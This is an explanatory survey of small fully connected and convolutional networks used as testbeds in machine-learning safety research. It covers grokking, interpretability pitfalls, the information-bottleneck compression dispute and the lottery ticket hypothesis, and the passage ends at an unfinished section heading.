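# Small fully connected and convolutional networks as testbeds in machine-learning safety research

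## What small test networks are and why researchers use them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives the outputs its designers want. The networks behind current chatbots have billions or trillions of parameters. Safety researchers study those networks, but they also build much smaller ones only for experiments, with about ten to a few hundred thousand parameters. The small network and its task serve as a testbed, where researchers can test a claim about neural networks under controlled conditions. Most of the claims are about what information a network holds, in what form, and how it gets from input to output.

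### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and another number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. Small networks commonly use ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, or tanh, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map, so adding layers would not expand what the network can compute.

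Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, writes a layer as x → σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, the matrix W holds the weights (one row per neuron), b holds the biases, and σ is the activation function. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the width of a hidden layer is its number of neurons. The values that flow through a network are its activations, and the pattern of activations that an input produces in a hidden layer is the network's representation of that input. The last layer of a classifier usually has no activation function and outputs raw scores, called logits, which a further formula converts to probabilities.

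The weights and biases together are the parameters. The weights start out random. Training then needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and a procedure for lowering it. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which changes every parameter by a small step in whichever direction reduces the loss:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

In this formula, w stands for all the parameters, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for the step size. A training run repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A network's architecture is its layers, their sizes, how they connect and which functions they apply. Two runs with the same architecture and different seeds generally end with different parameters.

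In a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Convolutional networks, which engineers developed mainly for images, use fewer parameters. Their early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and use the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge lies. Eight filters of 5 by 5 pixels, applied to a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, have 8 × (25 + 1) = 208 parameters. Each filter fits in 24 × 24 positions, so together they produce 4,608 outputs. A fully connected layer with as many outputs would need about 3.6 million parameters for the same image.

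### Layer sizes and parameter counts

Researchers describe a fully connected network by writing its layer sizes in order, starting with the input. One example is the 784-256-256-13 network in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Its inputs come from MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers when laid out in a row. The network then has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each and an output layer of 13 logits, ten for the digits and three auxiliary ones that don't represent any digit.

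In a fully connected network, the number of weights between two neighbouring layers is the product of their sizes, and each neuron in the later layer adds one bias. The parameter count is the sum of these weights and biases over all pairs of neighbouring layers.

| Connection | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 784 × 256 = 200,704 | 256 | 200,960 |
| First to second hidden layer | 256 × 256 = 65,536 | 256 | 65,792 |
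| Second hidden layer to output | 256 × 13 = 3,328 | 13 | 3,341 |
| Whole network | 269,568 | 525 | 270,093 |

The total assumes that every neuron has a bias, which the layer sizes don't specify. Many test networks are smaller still. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) trained 3,200 networks with layer sizes 64-48-32-16-10 and tanh in the hidden layers, because it needed a large population of trained networks to work on. With biases counted the same way, each has 5,386 parameters.

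Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That is about ten million times as many as the digit network has. Kimi uses only roughly 104 billion of them at any one time, but that is still some 385,000 times the size of the digit network. What counts as small has changed over time. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, a 2025 essay defending small models in neuroscience, traces the growth in network size from LeNet, a 1998 convolutional network with 60,000 parameters.

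### Reasons for working small

When researchers train a small network on an artificial task, they can know in advance what its weights should look like if it learns the task correctly, which they couldn't know for a network that sorts photographs. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with one hidden layer that was trained on sequences of thirty 1s and 0s to tell whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. If the network had learned this rule, its output should not depend on the other 27 digits, and anyone can check this by looking at the weights. The training set had only 1,200 sequences, and the network memorised them at first. It did well on those sequences but no better than chance on new ones, and it had large weights on all thirty positions. Much later, its accuracy on new sequences rose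 sharply, and by then the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk almost to nothing. Researchers call such a late jump in accuracy grokking.

The same task shows why it is useful to change one factor and keep the rest fixed. Pearce and colleagues varied the weight decay, a penalty during training that pushes weights towards zero. With too little weight decay, the network memorised the training examples and never learned the rule. A larger penalty produced grokking, and a still larger one made the network learn the rule without memorising first. With too much, it learned nothing. The late jump in grokking came when the penalty had removed the last weights on the irrelevant digits, so in this case the experimenters could identify its cause.

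Small networks also train fast enough for researchers to repeat an experiment with hundreds of random seeds, which is useful because the result of a single run may be due to luck. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) compares ordinary fully connected networks with a newer type that learns its activation functions during training, using hundreds of seeds for each. The fully connected networks performed much the same whatever the seed, but some seeds led to very large errors in the newer type. Researchers who ran each type only three times could easily have missed this.

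When a network has few enough parts, researchers can sometimes check every candidate explanation, even ones nobody would have thought to try. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks for this kind of work. The simplest one ARC analysed has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters, and it picks the smaller of two numbers. Its answer depends on the difference between two logits. Because the neurons use ReLU and have no biases, that difference is a linear function of the two inputs within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. Each region allows only a few possibilities: one input counts for more than the other, for less, or for about the same. ARC checked each region and found that the network is always right in four of them. In the other two, it errs only within a thin sliver next to the line where the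 two numbers are equal. The width of the sliver implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the network, and ARC does not consider the approach viable for a related network with 432 parameters.

Finally, some theorems hold exactly only for simple networks. Levine gives the example of the deep linear network, which has several layers of weights and no activation function. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out how such a network learns by gradient descent. The relation between inputs and outputs in the data splits into independent patterns, each with a strength s. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and the starting weights are small and line up with the patterns. Then in a network with two weight matrices, started in balance, the amount a that the network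 has learned of a pattern follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. Growth is slow while a is near zero, speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. Stronger patterns take off earlier, and if their take-off times lie far enough apart, the training error falls in steps with long flat stretches between them. So for this network there is a formula for what it learns and in what order. Mathematicians have since proved that some nonlinear networks with two layers also learn in stages, but as of September 2026 Levine counted an exact account for the nonlinear networks in practical use among the open problems.

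### Why safety research needs a known answer

Any branch of machine learning can use these advantages, but safety research particularly needs the first, because it often has to judge a network by more than its behaviour in tests. Two networks can fit the same training data equally well through different internal computations, then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Levine recounts the standard example, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. No test on the original levels could have revealed this, because both rules produce the same moves there. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computation its weights carry out, is meant to distinguish such cases by examining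 the network's internals.

Interpretability methods can go wrong without any visible sign. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found by a standard analysis that parts of its brain appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from machine learning, where most of the common methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It also tests BERT, a language network, with all its weights randomised so that it had learned nothing. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal components correlated with whether the sentence was favourable. These correlations are easy to remove with a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. In harder cases the effect is well above chance, and researchers can tell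 that it means little only by finding an effect of similar size in a random network.

Researchers can use a random network to catch a method that finds structure where there is none. To test whether a method finds the right structure, they need a case where they already know what that structure is. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first network's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches one feature, meaning one property of the input that the first network represents. On a large model, they can measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, but they have no list of the true features to compare with the dictionary.

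*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true features are known. The activations are built from 3,200 directions packed into 100 dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The experimenters gave each autoencoder a dictionary of the correct size and set it to use the correct number of features at once. Three designs accounted for 67 to 73 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth recovered nearly all of them, but only in the easier of two versions of the test. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, got a starker result from 200 training runs on artificial data in which some features tend to occur together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full set of features. The failures are harder to excuse because these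 tests, with activations constructed by the experimenters, are simpler than any trained network. A researcher who saw only the reconstruction scores would have had little reason to doubt the autoencoders.

Experiments that interfere with a network can also mislead. The Transmitter describes a study of a network with a single hidden neuron, in which silencing one neuron or connection at a time led to wrong conclusions about how the network worked. The researchers devised a way to silence combinations of parts and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

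### Three questions about any result

A striking result from an experiment on a small network may not be true of that network, even when every number in the paper is correct. The measurement may reflect the method more than the network, or the effect may appear with some seeds and vanish with others. Researchers can check by doing more runs, comparing against a random network, or using a second method of measurement, all of which take little compute at this size.

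Small differences in architecture can determine whether a network learns to generalize. Pearce and colleagues also trained a network with 24 hidden neurons and 3,216 parameters to add numbers on a clock face with 67 hours. With one matrix of weights before the hidden layer and one after, it never learned to handle new sums, with or without weight decay. It did learn when they replaced at least one of these matrices with a product of two. Multiplying those two together after training gives a single matrix again, so someone who saw only the finished network would not know that this choice had decided the outcome.

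*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large networks in real use. Repeating a toy-model experiment with another seed or layer size does little to show whether they do. Researchers have to look for the same effect in a large model, usually without knowing the right answer in advance.

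## The 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 network and the claim that learning compresses information

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed an explanation for why deep networks do well on examples they weren't trained on. They argued that a network first learns to predict the labels, then spends most of its training discarding information about the input that doesn't help predict them. Their main evidence came from a network with 294 parameters. When other researchers replaced its activation function, the hidden layers no longer discarded this information, and researchers have argued about why for almost a decade.

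### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a layer's representation T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Twelve fair coin flips have 4,096 equally likely outcomes and so an entropy of 12 bits. The mutual information between an input X and a representation T is the amount by which knowing T reduces the uncertainty about X:

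I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. If X is the twelve flips and T consists of only the first three, 9 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 3 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(T) − H(T|X). An ordinary trained network always produces the same activations for the same input, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) = H(T). For a fixed set of equally likely inputs, the mutual information therefore depends only on how many distinct activation patterns a layer produces and how evenly the inputs are spread over them.

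A later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot hold more information about the input or the label than the earlier layer does. This rule, the data processing inequality, is a useful check on any measurement of that information.

Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek had introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general way of defining a good summary of data. A good summary T keeps what X reveals about a label Y and drops the rest. Formally, it minimises

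I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where the number β sets how much a bit about the label is worth relative to a bit about the input. Tishby later proposed treating each layer of a network as such a summary. One can then plot the layer as a point with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis, in what he called the information plane, and watch the point move during training.

### The 2017 experiment

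For a large network these quantities are very hard to calculate. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) uses a task small enough to list every possible input. Each input is a pattern of twelve 1s and 0s, one for each of twelve points spread evenly over a sphere. The binary label depends only on features of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. Rotations sort the 4,096 patterns into 64 groups, and identifying the group takes at most 6 bits, so at least half of the 12 bits in an input are useless for predicting the label. The labeling rule also includes a little randomness, so the input provides about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

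The network has hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh neurons and an output layer of 2. To measure the information in a layer, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range, −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. They counted how many of the 4,096 inputs fell into each combination of bins. They trained 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples, training on 85 per cent of the inputs in the main runs.

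All 50 networks followed similar paths through the information plane. During the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase. The two used no weight decay or other explicit penalty that might have simplified the representations.

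Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of training. They used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. Early in training, the estimates from different batches mostly pointed in the same direction. After about 350 epochs, the error was low, and the differences between estimates had become much larger than the average estimate. They argued that the weights then wander at random among settings that keep the error low, and that this erases information in the layers about the input that the task doesn't need. They believed this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

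They also proposed an explanation for why depth helps. Networks with one hidden layer still had not captured the label well after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six did so within 400. If the time random wandering takes grows exponentially with the number of bits it has to remove, several layers that each remove a few bits will finish much sooner than one layer that removes them all.

One of their results fits poorly with the claim about generalisation. When they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the networks' overfitting largely to compression. Compression could therefore help or hurt, depending on the amount of data. They also acknowledged that the finding needed checking on larger problems. On MNIST they measured only the gradients, found the same change from agreement to noise, and inferred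 that compression would follow.

### ReLU and the saturation of tanh

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first repeated the experiment with the original code and saw both phases. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. A ReLU activation has no upper limit, so they set 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest activations that occurred in training. Information about the input now rose steadily in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer, whose two neurons still used a function that flattens out at both ends, showed compression. They got the same contrast on MNIST with a much larger network, 784-1024-20-20-20-10, and a method of estimating information that doesn't use bins. According to a review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), soft-sign, which flattens out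 at both ends, also gives compression, while soft-plus, which flattens out at only one, does not.

Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to saturation. A tanh neuron is saturated when its summed input is so large, positive or negative, that its activation is almost 1 or −1. Weights start small and grow during training, so tanh activations tend to move from the middle of their range to the ends.

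Saturation can limit the information estimate for the last hidden layer, which has three neurons. With 30 bins per neuron, the layer has 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 cells, enough to put each of the 4,096 inputs in its own cell, so the estimate could in principle reach the full 12 bits. If all three neurons are saturated for every input, each activation lies in either the lowest or the highest bin. The layer then occupies at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, and the estimate can be at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

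The activations may all still be different. The highest bin runs from 0.933 to 1, which covers every summed input above about 1.7. Sums of 2 and 3, for example, give activations of 0.964 and 0.995. The next layer receives two different numbers, but they count as the same value in the estimate.

Saxe and colleagues could calculate the effect exactly for a single hidden neuron with one normally distributed input. As the weight on a tanh neuron grows from zero, the binned information first rises, because the activations spread over more bins, and then falls towards 1 bit as nearly all of them end up in the two outermost bins. This reproduces the rise and fall of the 2017 plots without any labels or training. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero and share a bin, but the activations from the other half keep spreading out as the weight grows, so the information keeps rising.

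In an updated version published under the same title, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) narrowed the 2018 introduction's statement that ReLU does not exhibit a compression phase by adding "under standard training procedures". In both versions, they also dispute the other two parts of the theory, the link to generalisation and the role of randomness.

The experiments produced all four combinations of compressing or not and generalising well or badly. The original tanh network compressed and generalised, while the ReLU network generalised without compressing. A tanh network trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed but still overfitted somewhat. For deep linear networks, the information can be calculated without bins if one assumes a fixed amount of noise. These networks never compressed, and they generalised well or badly depending on the training data.

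Tanh networks compressed just as strongly when they were trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise between batches. The change in the gradients that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen on MNIST also appeared in networks that didn't compress, including ones trained on MNIST, so it can't be used to predict compression.

Saxe and colleagues found partial support for the idea that a network should ignore irrelevant input. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered to the task and 70 that were pure noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was learning the useful inputs, with no separate phase afterwards. The total information about the input showed no compression.

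### The reply, and what there is to estimate

The original authors replied on the public review site OpenReview while the critique was still under review for a conference. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. The original authors wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with two further estimators and still saw no compression. Another group later tested the disputed ReLU example with its own new estimator and did see the two phases.

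Part of the disagreement may come from differences between training runs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used bins that adjust to the activations in each layer. With the same ReLU architecture, some runs showed compression and others did not, and in some the compression came before the fitting. Both sides could therefore have shown a genuine plot of a ReLU network. These differences mostly cancelled out when averaged over 50 runs. The study found compression with several other activation functions that do not flatten out at both ends, so saturation is probably not the only cause of compression.

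*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Schwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, answers the ReLU objection by citing later studies that found compression without tanh. In one of them, a ReLU network trained on MNIST compressed only when the experimenters used weight decay. This result supports the claim that ReLU networks can compress, but it hardly supports the original claim that compression arises from ordinary training with no explicit penalty.

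By 2021 the literature was about evenly split. Drawing on a review by Bernhard Geiger, Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that observed the compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results. Schwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the six that did not, a study of infinitely wide networks.

A better estimator can't settle the question on its own, because the exact mutual information between input and layer is useless for these networks. If the inputs vary continuously, it is generally infinite, since a real number has infinitely many digits and a noiseless network carries them through to its activations. If the inputs come from a finite list, such as the 4,096 patterns, random initial weights and an invertible function like tanh mean that two different inputs practically never produce exactly the same activations. The mutual information therefore stays at its maximum, log₂ 4,096 =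 12 bits, in every layer throughout training.

All the movement in the 2017 plots therefore depends on sorting activations into bins, which the network itself does not do. With m bins and d neurons, the estimate cannot exceed d log₂ m bits, so the choice of m directly affects the estimate. Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins. The tanh networks showed two phases each time, but the estimated information rose with the number of bins. For ReLU with 30 bins, the measurement failed, since some later layers appeared to hold more information about the label than earlier ones, which the data processing inequality rules out.

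### Rounding the activations inside the network

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the problem by giving the network's activations the same limited precision as the measurement. After each layer, they rounded every activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values between that layer's lowest and highest activations, and passed only the rounded value to the next layer. This is 8-bit quantisation, which engineers use to run networks on phones. They applied it throughout training but left the gradients that update the weights unrounded. If two inputs produce the same pattern in a layer, the rest of the network processes them identically, so one can calculate the information exactly by counting patterns.

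They trained the tanh and ReLU versions 50 times each on the original task, for 8,000 epochs. The averages differed by layer:

| Layer | tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 10, 7, 5 and 4 neurons | Information high and almost constant | Fitting, with very little or no compression |
| Last hidden layer, 3 neurons | Fitting, interrupted by a brief compression, then a compression phase | Fitting, then a slight further rise in information about the input |
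| Output layer, 2 neurons | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |

Here the tanh network itself loses information, so its compression is not purely an artefact of binning. But the compression occurs in only one of the five hidden layers, and replacing tanh with ReLU removes it, as Saxe and colleagues had reported.

The amount of rounding also matters. At 32 bits, the usual computer precision, almost no information disappeared between layers. At 4 bits, or 16 values per neuron, more layers separated in the plots, which resembled those from binning, but the networks also fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that coarse bins leave out distinctions necessary for the network's task.

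The MNIST experiments used ReLU hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons, so all the information about a digit had to pass through two numbers. Despite the ReLU, these networks showed small compression phases after about 1,500 epochs, and they reached an accuracy of only about 90 per cent. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95 per cent, but their information about the input stayed at its maximum throughout training, and only the last layer differed. A convolutional network gave the same result. With more neurons, even rounded activations have so many possible combinations that each image produces a different one. The method is therefore uninformative for networks of a more usual width, although it gives an exact answer for the small network.

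### Five hidden layers or seven

The label 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 can describe two networks. If 12 is the input and 2 the output, the network has five hidden layers and 294 parameters, counting biases. If all seven numbers are hidden layers, the network also has a 12-number input and an output layer. With two output neurons, it is 12-12-10-7-5-4-3-2-2 and has 456 parameters.

The confusion over the number of hidden layers starts in the original paper. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write of "up to 7 fully connected hidden layers" and give the seven widths, and elsewhere they mention a first hidden layer of width 12. But the caption to one of their main plots describes a slightly different network, 12-10-8-6-4-2-1, and marks the first number as the input and the last as the output. Saxe and colleagues repeat the phrase about seven hidden layers, although their plots, made with the original code, contain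 six curves, which is the right number for five hidden layers and an output. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), from a doctoral course in Bolzano, still present the two phases and illustrate them with a "5-layer" network, with the caution that they were reported for one set-up and one estimator.

Cao, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory*, took the phrase literally and trained a network with seven hidden layers. They also trained one that matches the other reading, with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Both used Saxe and colleagues' released code and data. With ReLU, both networks showed fitting, but only the one with seven hidden layers showed compression. Someone who misread the description could therefore have concluded that the 2018 critique had failed to replicate. But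 Cao and colleagues mention no repeated runs, and ReLU networks with the same architecture can differ this much between seeds, so the extra layers may not explain the difference.

Cao and colleagues offer their results as a defence of the theory. They rearrange the bottleneck formula so that a network should reduce its information about the input when β is below 1 and increase it when β is above 1, and they suppose that training determines β. This account fits every plot in the dispute, but it can predict a plot only if someone can work out β before seeing it.

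### Binary networks and larger convolutional ones

A more drastic form of rounding is to let each hidden neuron output only 0 or 1. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 such networks on the original task, MNIST and two other image datasets. A layer of d binary neurons has 2^d possible patterns, so the information is finite and easy to calculate. But the estimate is reliable only with enough inputs. When a layer has far more possible patterns than the sample has inputs, nearly every input gets its own pattern, and the estimate stays at the logarithm of the sample size regardless of the true value. They estimate that 10,000 test images are enough for layers of up to ten binary neurons, and that the roughly 800 held-out inputs of the original task are enough for up to seven.

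They make the same criticism of Lorenzen and colleagues. Eight neurons with 256 values each have about 10^19 possible patterns, and estimating their distribution reliably would take around 10^35 samples. The objection is sound for MNIST, where the images are a sample from all the digits people might write. It is much weaker for the twelve-bit task, because Lorenzen and colleagues used all 4,096 possible inputs and so had nothing to estimate from a sample.

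Most of the binary networks ended training with at least 25 per cent less information about the input than at their peak. But in the runs that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the peak came at the first epoch, because binary neurons with random weights already produce a wide variety of patterns. Much of this compression is therefore a decline from the start of training, unlike the late second phase of compression reported in 2017.

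They also tested whether compression is linked to generalisation, by varying the weight decay and correlating the information a layer kept about the input with accuracy on held-out data. If compression helps, the correlation should be negative. On MNIST, it was −0.76 for one architecture and +0.78 for another. On the original twelve-bit task, it was about +0.5 in the two layers small enough to measure reliably, so networks that kept more information tended to do better. The results are mixed partly because a layer can lose information either by dropping what is irrelevant or by failing to learn the task.

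Researchers have also looked for compression in networks much closer to those used in practice. Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, studied a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with connections that skip over layers. They trained further models to decode information from the layers instead of sorting activations into bins, and they reported compression during training even though the network used ReLU-family activation functions. A later group found fitting and compression in VGG16, another large convolutional network, with an estimator designed for wide layers. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the VGG16 estimates satisfied the data processing inequality in all but one layer, which makes them more plausible than the ReLU estimates with 30 bins but still not exact.

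Spiridonov and colleagues measured something easier. In nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they tested how well a linear formula could use a layer's output to reconstruct the small patch of input that produced it. The score is the share of the patch's variation that the formula recovers. In seven of the nine networks, it fell from nearly 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. A narrow layer loses some of its input whatever its weights are, so they also scored each layer with random weights in place of the trained ones. Across 13 trained models, including four trained on smaller images, the average difference between the trained and random scores ranged from −0.10 to +0.04. It was negative in ten of them, so the trained layers usually passed on slightly less of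 their input, but most of the loss occurred without any learning. In ResNet50 the average difference was only −0.003, even though training had changed the layers. Copying the directions of the trained weights into a random layer made more of the input recoverable, while copying their relative strengths made less of it recoverable, and in the trained network such effects nearly cancelled out.

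## The lottery ticket hypothesis, from a 300-100 network to larger ones

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018. It concerns only how accurate a network is and how fast it learns. Both are easy to measure at any network size, unlike information, whose measurement was the main issue in the bottleneck dispute. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment on larger networks, and within about a year they had to revise the hypothesis.

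### The hypothesis and the procedure

Engineers often prune a trained network by deleting its least important weights. They can remove more than 90 per cent of the weights without harming accuracy. But when they retrained a pruned network from new random weights, it usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) suggested that the new weights caused this. They hypothesised that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network's accuracy if it is trained alone from its original initial weights. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because random initialisation happened to give it weights that train well.

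Let θ₀ be a network's initial weights and m a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) after j steps, with test accuracy a. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that, for some mask with few 1s, the subnetwork trained alone reaches its own lowest validation loss in j′ ≤ j steps, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a.

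Frankle and Carbin searched for such masks with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, typically the 20 per cent closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values, and repeat from step 2.

Finding a ticket requires training the network many times to learn which weights it could have started without. To test whether the initial weights matter, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random values for the surviving weights.

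### Results on LeNet-300-100 and three convolutional networks

The main test network was LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network for MNIST with layer sizes 784-300-100-10, not the convolutional LeNet of 1998. It has 235,200 + 30,000 + 1,000 = 266,200 weights, excluding biases. The small output layer lost only 10 per cent of its weights per round, so 15 rounds left about 9,500 weights (3.6 per cent of the total).

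Pruning at first improved the network. With 21 per cent of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the original network. With 13.5 per cent left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher, a noticeable gain for a network that already gets about 98 per cent of digits right. Its speed and accuracy fell back to the original levels only when 3.6 per cent of the weights were left. In the control with fresh random weights, the subnetworks learned more slowly the more they were pruned, and their accuracy was already falling below the original network's with 21 per cent of the weights left.

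Because the network trains quickly, Frankle and Carbin could run variations of it more than 3,000 times. They ruled out some simple explanations along the way:

- The winning weights did not start out close to their final values. They moved further during training than the other weights did.
- Deleting the smallest weights before any training gave worse results than the control, so a large initial value is not enough.
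- Drawing new values from the winning weights' own distribution did little better than drawing them from the usual one.

The exact initial weights were not critical either, since adding noise half as large as their spread barely changed the accuracy. With wider or narrower hidden layers, the tickets' accuracy still fell back to that of the original network at about the same absolute size, between 9,000 and 15,000 weights.

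Frankle and Carbin repeated the experiment with three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The networks have two, four and six convolutional layers respectively, followed by fully connected layers of 256, 256 and 10 neurons.

| Network | Reported weights | Validation accuracy before pruning | Largest gain in test accuracy | Largest gain in speed |
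|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 68% | 3.4 points, with 4.6% of weights left | 3.5 times, with 8.8% left |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 75% | 3.5 points, with 11.1% left | 3.5 times, with 9.2% left |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 79% | 3.3 points, with 26.4% left | 2.5 times, with 15.1% left |

The deeper networks have fewer weights because a step after every second convolutional layer halves the height and width of the image, which leaves fewer inputs for the first fully connected layer. The calculation that reproduces the totals for Conv-2 and Conv-4 gives about 2.3 million weights for Conv-6, so the reported figure is either a mistake or reflects some undocumented difference in design. All three networks stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2 per cent of the weights remained.

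The control gave a less clear result for Conv-2 and Conv-4. With fresh random weights, moderately pruned versions kept or improved their accuracy, so the initial weights could not be the whole explanation. In LeNet-300-100, the masks found by pruning also did better with fresh weights than random masks of the same size, but the convolutional networks showed no significant difference. Frankle and Carbin attribute this to the mostly blank edges of MNIST images. A fully connected network can benefit from dropping its connections to those pixels, whereas a convolutional filter passes over the whole image.

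### Failure on deeper networks

Frankle and Carbin also tried two deeper networks on CIFAR-10: VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, and a 20-layer network they called ResNet-18. Frankle and his co-authors later corrected the second name to ResNet-20. ResNet-20 has only about 271,000 parameters, roughly as many as LeNet-300-100, so the number of weights can't explain why these two networks behaved differently.

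At the usual learning rate of 0.1 (the step size in gradient descent), the procedure found no winning tickets in either network, because the subnetworks did no better with their original weights than with new random ones. At a rate of 0.01 the original weights helped again, but low rates also made the whole network less accurate. The best ResNet tickets reached 89.5 per cent accuracy, while the whole network reached 90.5 per cent at the higher rate.

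Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, partly solved the problem. VGG-19 then had winning tickets with as little as 1.5 per cent of its weights, even at a rate of 0.1. For the ResNet, warmup worked at rates up to 0.03, but Frankle and Carbin found no settings that worked at 0.1.

Around the same time, Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported that pruned networks could learn well from new random weights. The two findings are compatible because the groups had pruned by different amounts. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 can lose up to 80 per cent of its weights and still match the original network when trained from new random weights. The initial weights mattered only when more than that was pruned.

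### Resetting to an early point in training

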